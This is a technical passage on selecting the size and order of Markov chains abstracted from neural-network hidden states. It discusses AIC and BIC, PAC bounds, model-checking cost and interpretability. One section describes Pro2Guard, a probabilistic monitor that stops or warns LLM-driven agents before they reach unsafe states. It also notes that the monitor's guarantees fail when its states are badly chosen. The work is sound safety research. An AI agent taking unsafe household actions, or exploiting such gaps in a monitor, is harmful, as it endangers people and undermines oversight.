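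If the states are clusters instead of grid cells, p also includes the parameters that describe the vectors inside each cluster. For 32 clusters in eight dimensions, the transition table has 992 free probabilities. Giving each cluster a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance on every axis adds 512 parameters, or 1,408 if the axes can be correlated. The penalty can therefore depend more on how the analyst models the vectors within clusters than on the transitions between them.

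The number of states also affects which order looks best. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) studied the paths people take through websites. Its methods favoured order 0 or 1 when the states were individual pages, but order 2 or 3 when each page was replaced with its topic.

Singer and colleagues attribute the result for pages to too little data for so many states. The result for topics doesn't prove that people remember several steps, because merging pages can create the same pattern, as merging states 1 and 2 did in the three-state example. An analyst who merges clusters should therefore choose the order again.

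### What the theorems guarantee

In *Determination of the order of a Markov chain by Akaike's information*, Tong proposed AIC as an objective way to choose the order of a chain. According to *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* (2012), Katz later proved that AIC is inconsistent because it has a positive probability of overestimating the order, however large the sample.

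The probability that AIC selects too high an order depends strongly on the number of states, K. For a chain with two states and a true order of 1, the log-likelihood ratio statistic for order 2 has two degrees of freedom. It exceeds the AIC limit of 4 with probability e⁻², or 13.5%, and more data does not change this. Under BIC, the limit rises with the sample size n, and the probability for two states is 1/n. Under AIC, the probability is 2% with three states and only 0.03% with four, so the inconsistency of AIC is a minor problem for chains with more than a few well-sampled states.

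Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that minimising BIC eventually gives the correct order and keeps giving it as the sequence grows. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs assumes no upper limit on the order. It requires a stationary chain of finite order in which every state can be reached from every other.

Their announcement of the result, *Consistency of the BIC order estimator* (1999), outlines the proof. The main difficulty is that long histories are rare, so their frequencies could be poor estimates of their true probabilities. The proof shows that the frequencies of all histories come uniformly close to the true probabilities, as long as their length grows no faster than a certain multiple of log n. A separate argument rules out longer histories.

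They also found that the Bayesian calculation that BIC approximates can fail. For a sequence of fair die rolls, the correct order is 0, but the order with the highest Bayesian score grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. At a very high order, no history occurs twice, so the Bayesian model always gives each face its starting probability of 1/6, which is correct for a fair die. At order 0, the model estimates the six probabilities from the data, and small errors in these estimates lower its score.

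Roos and Zou reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They estimated the smaller terms that BIC's approximation leaves out and added them back. For Markov chains, this made the selected models much less accurate, and they recommend keeping the criterion simple.

Consistency doesn't guarantee good performance on small samples, where both *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* and *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* report that AIC does better than BIC. BIC can also select too few states. *A likelihood-based Bayesian inference framework* (2025) simulated 100 movement data sets of 400 points from each of three four-state models, then compared four-state and three-state fits. For one model, AIC favoured the correct four states in 58% of data sets, while BIC favoured three states in 94%. For another, AIC was right in 89% and BIC in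 58%.

### Why extracted traces are a difficult case

Chains extracted from hidden vectors rarely meet the conditions of these theorems. Traces that end in "success" or "failure" states violate the requirement that every state can be reached from every other. Joining the traces with a restart marker can fix this, but other violations are harder to repair.

Clustered traces may have no finite order. In the merged process with cells A and B, every extra step of history improves the prediction a little. The order with the lowest BIC therefore keeps rising with the amount of data:

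| Order | Gain over the previous order, nats per transition | Transitions needed for a lower BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | About 80 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | About 2 million |

An order of 3 selected from such data reflects how much history can be estimated from 10,000 transitions, which may differ from how much the network uses.

Repeated text is another problem, because n then overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose that the true order is 1, there are four clusters, and the 20,000 transitions are 2,000 independent ones, each appearing ten times. Adding a second step of history increases the log-likelihood by chance, on average by 18 nats on the 2,000 independent transitions and by 180 on all 20,000. BIC requires a gain of 178 nats, so it would wrongly favour order 2 about half the time, and AIC would almost always do so. Several answers to one prompt are not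 exact copies, but they often share long passages, which has a similar but weaker effect.

The theorems also assume that the states are fixed in advance, but k-means learns them from the data. In eight dimensions, 32 cluster centres add 256 fitted numbers that the parameter count Kʳ(K − 1) omits. This omission matters less when the analyst compares orders on one clustering, because every candidate uses the same centres. Learning the clusters from one set of prompts and counting transitions in another avoids the problem but leaves less data for each step.

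Empty rows can make the comparison meaningless. With 100 clusters and 100,000 transitions, order 2 has 980,100 more parameters than order 1. Even if the order-1 chain were no better than guessing and the order-2 chain were perfect, the log-likelihood would rise by only 100,000 × ln 100, or about 460,000 nats. To select order 2, AIC requires a gain of 980,100 nats and BIC about 5.6 million, so both would select order 1 whatever the traces contained.

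Counting only the observed transitions as parameters makes the penalty too small. A history that occurs once has one observed successor, so its row fits perfectly and appears to have no free probabilities. A model consisting only of such rows would have no penalty. Unless the analyst knows in advance which transitions are impossible, held-out traces are a safer way to compare models with many rare histories.

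### Tuning state merging

The parameter ε controls how readily histories merge. Dong and colleagues took their value of ε from experiments by Mao and colleagues, who developed the merging algorithm, but a value that suited the earlier data may not suit traces from a different network.

BIC could choose ε for each data set, because all the merged models describe the same traces over the same clusters. In the earlier illustration, the test as written would merge the two nodes with 30 and 10 visits at ε = 64.

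Keeping the nodes apart improves the log-likelihood of the next step by 11.9 nats and adds two free probabilities. The illustration has 310 steps, including the endings of traces, so the BIC penalty for the two probabilities is 5.7 nats, and the model that keeps the nodes apart has the lower BIC. The analyst could fit models over a range of ε values and keep the one with the lowest BIC, but this would not solve the problems of rare histories and repeated text.

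### HMMs with too many states

When the symbols are fixed, an analyst can also use AIC and BIC to compare HMMs with different numbers of unseen states, but the theory is weaker here. Pohle and colleagues note that the consistency of BIC is not fully established for HMMs. *Learning Rates and States from Biophysical Time Series* (2009) explains why the usual derivation fails. That derivation assumes independent observations and a single best set of parameters. But an HMM's observations depend on each other through its unseen states, and renumbering those states doesn't change the fit, so a model with four unseen states has 24 equally good solutions.

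Pohle and colleagues tested what happens when the HMM itself is slightly wrong. They simulated data resembling the step lengths of an animal that switches between two behaviours. In seven scenarios, they added a feature that the fitted models ignored. They produced 100 data sets of 5,000 observations per scenario and fitted HMMs with two to five states. The table shows how often each criterion gave the correct answer of two:

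| Ignored feature | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (0.5% of observations) | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Unusual distribution within a state | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching that depends on time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Non-geometric time spent in a state | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching that depends on two past states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Correlated observations within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |
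| None (correct model) | 37% | 100% | 100% |

BIC always selected the correct number of states when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, BIC usually selected three states, except where the error came from differences between individuals. AIC performed badly even with the correct model, and when observations were correlated it selected five states, the largest number available, in 72% of cases.

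Hidden vectors have close parallels to several of these features. Successive vectors in one cluster are often correlated, different prompts are like different individuals, and merging unlike vectors produces non-geometric visit lengths, as in cell A. Fitting an HMM to a network is therefore likely to add states that compensate for the HMM's wrong assumptions.

Such states can still be useful. In the outlier scenario, the two-state model estimated the mean step length of the faster behaviour as 4.11, when the true value was 4. Adding a third state, which absorbed the outliers, brought the estimate to 3.99. Pohle and colleagues would accept extra states for forecasting but often prefer the smaller model when the states need to be interpreted. Ideally, they would correct the model's assumptions, for example by allowing a more flexible distribution within each state.

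ICL, the third criterion in the table, resembles BIC but also favours states that overlap little. This preference suited most of these scenarios, where the two behaviours were quite distinct. Pohle and colleagues also constructed cases with overlapping states, in which ICL did much worse than BIC.

With large data sets, the criteria may not select a moderate number of states. *Reveal cell type-specific regulatory elements and their characterized histone code classes* describes HMMs of the genome with 5 to 70 states, and both AIC and BIC fell throughout that range. In *Systematic discovery of conservation states for single-nucleotide annotation of the human genome*, BIC generally fell from 2 states to 100, the limit the researchers had set to keep computation and analysis manageable.

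This can happen because the total gain in fit grows in proportion to n, while the BIC penalty grows only with log n. With 100 symbols, going from 20 to 21 unseen states adds 139 parameters. For a million steps, BIC requires a total gain of 960 nats, so an improvement of 0.001 nats per step is enough. If the criterion is lowest at the edge of the range tested, it has not identified a number of states, and the analyst has to choose one on other grounds.

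### Regimes in language-model reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied information criteria to the hidden states of language models. They recorded a hidden vector at the end of each sentence while eight models worked through reasoning and question-answering tasks, which gave about 9,800 traces with 40,000 transitions between sentences. They removed very small movements and used PCA to find 40 directions that captured about half the variance.

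A single linear rule for predicting the next vector explained about 51% of the variance. Its errors formed several groups, which Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign that the models switch between different phases of reasoning, or regimes. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the errors and report that BIC and AIC suggest four regimes. They then built a model with a separate linear rule for each regime and a Markov chain for the switches between regimes. This model explained about 68% of the variance on held-out traces.

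If each Gaussian has a full covariance matrix, adding one to the mixture adds 861 parameters. With 40,000 transitions, the addition lowers BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 4,600 nats, and lowers AIC only if it raises it by more than 861. For both criteria to be lowest at four Gaussians, the fourth must have raised the log-likelihood by more than about 4,600 nats and a fifth must raise it by less than 861. Such a sharp drop would be good evidence that four Gaussians describe the errors better than three or five.

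It would be weaker evidence for four phases of reasoning. The mixture ignores the order of the errors, and it can use several Gaussians to describe one phase whose errors are not Gaussian, just as the HMMs in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues used extra states to fit an unusual distribution. The data also combine eight language models and several sets of questions, so some groups may reflect differences between models or question sets. Carson and Reisizadeh describe the underlying structure as more complex and give computational tractability as another reason for using four.

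The improvement from 51% to 68% shows that four regimes predict better than one, but not that four predict better than three or five. An analyst could test this by fitting the full switching model with each number of regimes and scoring each fit on held-out traces. Comparing how often each regime occurs in each language model would show whether the regimes mainly distinguish one language model from another.

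## What more states cost in model checking and in reading

A larger chain takes longer to check, needs more data before an analyst can guarantee its probabilities, and is harder for a person to understand. The checking time is negligible for a chain of a few hundred states, but the other two problems can be serious even for small chains.

### Solving for a reachability probability

To compute the probability of ever reaching a failure state, a model checker such as PRISM or Storm first searches the graph of possible transitions. States with no path to failure get probability 0, and failure itself gets 1. Every other state s has an unknown probability x(s), which satisfies

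x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) x(t)

The equation x = 0.1 + 0.5x in the first section is the simplest case of the linear system solved in model checking, which has one equation per state. Solving K equations by elimination takes about K³/3 multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, that takes about a hundredth of a second for 300 states, nine seconds for 3,000 and two and a half hours for 30,000.

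For large chains, model checkers usually start instead with a guess for every unknown and repeatedly recompute all of them from the equations until the values settle. Each round takes one multiplication per non-zero transition, so a chain with few successors per state needs much less computation than its number of states suggests. Memory also grows with the number of non-zero transitions, at about 12 bytes each (eight for the probability and four for the destination).

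The number of rounds depends on how quickly runs reach an outcome. If a chain leaves its undecided states with probability 0.002 per step, each round removes 0.2% of the remaining error. Reducing the error by a factor of a million then takes about 6,900 rounds. A query with a limit of N steps takes exactly N rounds.

Even the finest grid that Du and colleagues built for *DeepStellar* would fit in a laptop's memory, since its 38 million distinct transitions need about 460 megabytes. Unsmoothed chains can't have more non-zero transitions than the data contain, so the size of the data set limits the computation needed to solve them. Smoothing every entry of the transition table removes this limit. It would create 2.5 × 10¹⁴ non-zero entries for the 15.8 million visited cells of that grid.

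For models too large to solve, an analyst can simulate runs and count how many fail. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, did this with PRISM models of up to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ states. About 38,000 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whatever the number of states. A rival method that also analysed the transition graph exceeded the 5-gigabyte memory limit on one model and the 15-minute time limit on another. However, engineers describe such models in short programs, and nobody could estimate a chain of that size by counting observed transitions.

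### Histories and deadlines multiply the states

Recording r steps of history turns K states into as many as Kʳ, each with up to K successors. These are the sizes when every combination is possible:

| States K | Order r | Expanded states | Transitions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 12 KB |
| 32 | 2 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 0.4 MB |
| 32 | 3 | 32,768 | 1.05 million | 13 MB |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 90,000 | 1.1 MB |
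| 300 | 2 | 90,000 | 27 million | 324 MB |
| 300 | 3 | 27 million | 8.1 billion | 97 GB |

The property being checked can also add states. A rule such as "after the light turns green, the car must start within 100 steps" depends on how long the car has been waiting, which the current state may not record. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) handles such rules with an automaton that runs alongside the chain. The automaton has 103 states: an idle state, a countdown from 100 to 0, and a violation state. The model checker then works on pairs of a chain state and an automaton state, and computes the probability of reaching a violation.

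With this rule, a chain of 300 states becomes a product of up to 30,900 states and 9.3 million transitions, which is still easy to solve. If each state records two steps of history, the product can have 9.3 million states and 2.8 billion transitions, which would take more than 30 gigabytes to store.

Pro2Guard, called ProbGuard in a later version, monitors agents driven by language models and uses PRISM to compute probabilities. In tests with household agents, this took 430 milliseconds per decision on average. Most of that time was probably the overhead of running PRISM, because the largest chain that Wang and Sun timed had 32 states, and solving 32 equations takes far less than a millisecond. Computing the answer for every state in advance reduced the time per decision to 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16 and under 50 with 32.

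### Visits needed for a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. It gives a simple estimate of how much data a guarantee requires:

1. Let p be a transition probability and q its observed frequency over m visits to the starting state. The probability that q is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).
2. A chain with K states has K² possible transitions. The probability that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 2K² exp(−2mε²). This step is called a union bound.
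3. Setting the sum equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the visits needed for 95% confidence:

m = ln(2K² / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01, the results are:

| States K | Visits per state | Total if all states are equally common | Total if the rarest state takes 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41,500 | 415,000 | 41.5 million |
| 100 | 64,500 | 6.45 million | 64.5 million |
| 1,000 | 87,500 | 87.5 million | 87.5 million |

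The number of visits needed per state grows only with the logarithm of K, but every state must be visited that often, so rare states can matter more than the number of states. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, prove that this kind of dependence is unavoidable when the data are one long sequence. The length needed depends on the frequency of the rarest state and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

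Such bounds can also be vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) tested another type of bound on simulated sequences of 10 to 10,000 steps and found it vacuous for small samples but informative for larger ones.

An error of 0.01 is small for a transition with probability 0.4, but it is ten times the true value for one with probability 0.001. Estimating the smaller probability to within 0.0001 requires 184 million visits under Hoeffding's inequality, even for a single transition, because the inequality allows for the worst case, a probability near one half. Bazille and colleagues use a bound that takes the observed frequency into account, and it requires about 786,000 visits.

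### Guarantees for a whole chain

Analysts usually care more about the answer to a query than about single transitions. Bazille and colleagues therefore give rules for when to stop collecting data so that the answer is within ε of the truth with a chosen confidence, which is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. One rule covers the probability that a run fails before returning to its start. Another covers all properties in CTL, a logic that can express properties such as reaching one set of states without passing through another.

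They tested both rules on five artificial systems, with an allowed error of 0.1 and 95% confidence:

| States | Possible transitions | Observations for one failure probability | Observations for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

The 64-state system, which models nine components that fail and get repaired, needed 23 times as many observations as the 200-state one, because a guarantee for every property has to cover what happens after all nine components fail together, which they hardly ever do. Estimating the failure probability, the chance that all nine fail before a run returns to its start, took only 1,386 observations, because an analyst can conclude that such a failure is extremely unlikely without observing one.

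The figure of 79,823 for 200 states appears too low. It amounts to about 400 visits per state, or two per possible transition, so the errors in a row add up to about 0.54 on average. The theorem behind the guarantee assumes this sum is at most 0.1, but the published stopping rule limits only the largest error in the row. Reducing the average sum to 0.1 would take about 12,700 visits per state, or 2.5 million in total.

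The guarantee for all CTL properties also requires the analyst to know which transitions are possible. An engineer may know this for a system they designed, but nobody knows it for clusters of hidden vectors, where a transition missing from the data may be impossible or just rare.

### Small errors in long runs

A tiny error in one transition probability can have a large effect on what the chain predicts for a long run. Suppose a run fails with probability 0.001 at each step, succeeds with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. It eventually fails half the time. If the analyst estimates the failure rate as 0.0015, the chain gives a failure probability of 0.0015/0.0025, or 60%.

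An error of 0.0005 per step thus becomes an error of 0.1 over a whole run. In the estimated chain, a run lasts 400 steps on average, so the extra 0.0005 per step causes a failure in 20% of runs. Half of those runs would have failed later anyway, so the failure rate rises by 10 percentage points.

Bazille and colleagues prove a general limit on this growth. Let η be the largest sum of absolute errors in any row of the transition table, and let c be the lowest probability, from any undecided state, of reaching an outcome within ℓ steps. An undecided state here is one from which the target is still reachable. If the true and estimated chains have the same possible transitions, the error in a reachability probability is less than

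ℓη / c

In the example, η is 0.001, because the estimate for failure is too high by 0.0005 and the estimate for continuing is too low by the same amount. With ℓ = 1, c is 0.0025 in the estimated chain, and the limit is 0.4, four times the actual error of 0.1. In an example from the paper, the limit is only twice the actual error.

Adding states doesn't reduce the number of steps a chain has to predict. If a language model produces 500 tokens before an answer counts as a success or failure, a chain with one step per token has to predict 500 steps. Using one step per sentence, as Carson and Reisizadeh did, would leave fewer steps over which errors can build up, but also fewer transitions for estimating the chain's probabilities.

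A small error can also change the verdict on a formula with a threshold. If the true failure probability is 0.0099 and the requirement is at most 0.01, an estimate that is 0.0002 too high turns a pass into a fail. The analyst should therefore report the probability and its uncertainty along with the verdict.

### What the guarantee covers

These results assume that the system is a Markov chain over known states. A neural network's clustered trace generally isn't one, because clustering rarely produces a lumpable partition. In the merged process from the second section, an error bound that assumes A and B form a Markov chain would be close to zero with enough data, but the chain would still underestimate the probability of a 20-step visit to A by a factor of three.

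An important exception arises when every trace runs until it succeeds or fails and the analyst estimates the transitions by plain counting, without smoothing. The chain's overall probability of failure then equals the share of traces that failed. This is because each trace enters and leaves every intermediate state equally often, except the state where it starts, and the chain's equations have only one solution consistent with those counts. Bazille and colleagues prove a version of this result for runs that end when they fail or return to the start.

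In the first section's example, the ten departures from W came from five complete traces. One of the five failed, and that share, 0.2, matches the equation's result.

This holds even if the clustered trace is not Markov. The guarantee for this one probability therefore applies to the network itself, provided the traces are independent samples of how people will use it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 traces are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the analyst could get the same estimate by counting failures, without building a chain.

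The overall failure probability can't help to choose the number of states, K, because chains with 10 and 1,000 states built from the same traces give the same value, as long as success and failure have their own states. A close match between this value and the observed failure rate is therefore no evidence that the partition is good. The chains can differ in the probability of failure from an intermediate state or within a limited number of steps, and the Markov assumption matters for those probabilities.

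### Monitoring agents with a learned chain

Pro2Guard computes the risk from the agent's current state. Its states come from observed behaviour rather than hidden vectors. Wang and Sun define each state by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each question can double the number of states, so three questions give up to eight states and five give up to 32.

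In one example, the unsafe state is a microwave switched on with a fork inside. In a five-state chain, counting the end of the task as a state, the probability of reaching the unsafe state is 0.04 from the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor would intervene at that point, before the agent turns the microwave on.

The main test used a simulated household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 traces per task to estimate each chain. The monitor intervened whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9:

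| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Small chains can therefore help reduce unsafe behaviour, although stopping the agent left most tasks unfinished. The reduction is weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate. In a separate test on simulated driving, the monitor gave advance warning of every violation, but it also raised false alarms in 75% of safe cases with a threshold of 0.5 and in all of them at 0.7. At 0.3, there were no false alarms. Wang and Sun attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error.

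The 30 traces fall well short of what a guarantee requires, as Wang and Sun acknowledge. For a single failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality with 30 traces allows an error of about 0.25 at 95% confidence. For an error of 0.1, they calculate the following requirements:

| Setting | Guarantee | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Household agents | All CTL properties | 530 to 100,000 |
| Driving | One reachability property | 185 to 1,016 |

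A guarantee for all CTL properties was impractical for driving. The car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, and some transitions between states have probabilities below 0.00001. Errors can therefore grow by a factor ℓ/c of between 10 million and 100 million, and the number of visits required increases with the square of this factor.

The lower requirement for driving relies on the theorem about failure from the start of a run. The failure probability a chain gives from an intermediate state may not match the share of traces that failed after reaching that state, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee the estimates that trigger interventions later in a run.

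Wang and Sun also point out that their guarantees don't cover a bad choice of states. If an agent's risk depends on something the yes-or-no questions leave out, such as an earlier instruction, more traces won't correct the estimate. Clusters of hidden vectors have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because nobody has written down what each cluster is supposed to represent.

### Reading a diagram of 40 states

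People can read far fewer states than a solver can handle. Wang and colleagues chose 40 states for DeepSeer, their debugging tool for RNNs, to balance agreement with the network against the effort of inspecting the state diagram. Agreement was lower with fewer states and barely improved beyond 40. They reduced the hidden vectors from 256 dimensions to 20 before clustering them into states.

The diagram shows each state as a circle. The circle is larger if more inputs pass through the state, and its colour shows the prediction that usually follows. Clicking a circle shows the words and phrases that most often lead to that state. Another view lists sequences of states that tend to change the network's prediction, or that occur only in misclassified examples. Users can also type in a sentence and see what the network would predict after each word.

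Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeer on 28 graduate students with some machine learning experience. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time by estimating how much each word contributed. The participants spent up to 30 minutes exploring an RNN that classified either Quora questions or news articles, then had ten minutes to explain five of its errors.

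| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Errors explained reasonably, out of 5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median rating out of 7 | 5 | 4 |

Some explanations depended on the order of states. One participant noticed that an article about football moved to a state associated with world news at the word "UK" and stayed there. No LIME user gave this kind of explanation.

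The differences are large, but the study doesn't show how much the diagram contributed. The LIME interface had neither a diagram nor a list of patterns, and DeepSeer's users also saw the prediction after each word. All 14 users found those predictions useful, compared with 11 for the diagram, and the predictions come from the network without clustering. Two of the researchers also decided which explanations were correct, partly by inspecting the network's hidden states. This may have favoured DeepSeer, which displays those states.

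Four of the 14 DeepSeer users found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming. Its 40 states can have 1,600 transitions between them, so the arrows may be harder to follow than the states. All 14 users saw 40 states, so it is unknown whether 20 would have been easier to understand or 80 more informative.

### Small diagrams with unclear states

Having few states doesn't guarantee that each one means something. In a demonstration with a network that detects toxic comments, one DeepSeer state was easy to name. Its common words included "stupid" and "idiot", and the network's prediction in that state was negative about 89% of the time. But a single sequence of three states covered "hypocrisy", "suck it up" and "ignorant of". These phrases are all disapproving, but it isn't obvious what else they share or whether the network treats them alike because they are disapproving.

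An RNN's hidden vector summarises the whole sentence so far, while a list of common phrases mainly shows the latest words. Two sentences can therefore reach the same state for different reasons, and using fewer states can make this worse. Suppose a network tracks whether a comment is hostile and whether the current words are inside a quotation. Four clusters could separate the four combinations, but two clusters have to mix some of them. The smaller diagram is easier to read, but a reader who labels one of its states "hostile" may miss that it also contains quoted insults.

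In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) make states easier to describe by drawing boundaries along quantities that people already understand. They studied how a program's movements through a maze changed as it learned. Their algorithm starts with one state covering the whole maze and repeatedly splits a state by horizontal or vertical position. It chooses the split that best distinguishes movements at different stages of learning, and stops when the improvement falls below a fixed penalty.

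A penalty of 0.05 gave 12 rectangular states, each of which a reader can find on a map of the maze. A higher penalty would have given fewer states. Bewley and colleagues also grouped the 750 learning episodes into ten periods, because a separate chain for each episode would have had too few transitions to be useful.

The penalty makes the preference for a small diagram explicit, but the user still has to choose the size of the penalty. The method is also harder to apply to hidden vectors, because a PCA coordinate usually has no everyday meaning. A reader learns nothing about the text from a state defined as "between 0.2 and 0.4 on the third coordinate", even though its boundary is precise.

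An analyst can check whether the states have usable meanings by giving each one a short label based on the training examples, then having another person use the labels to guess which state each new phrase leads to. If the guesses are no more accurate than always picking the most common state, the labels don't explain the diagram, however few states it has.
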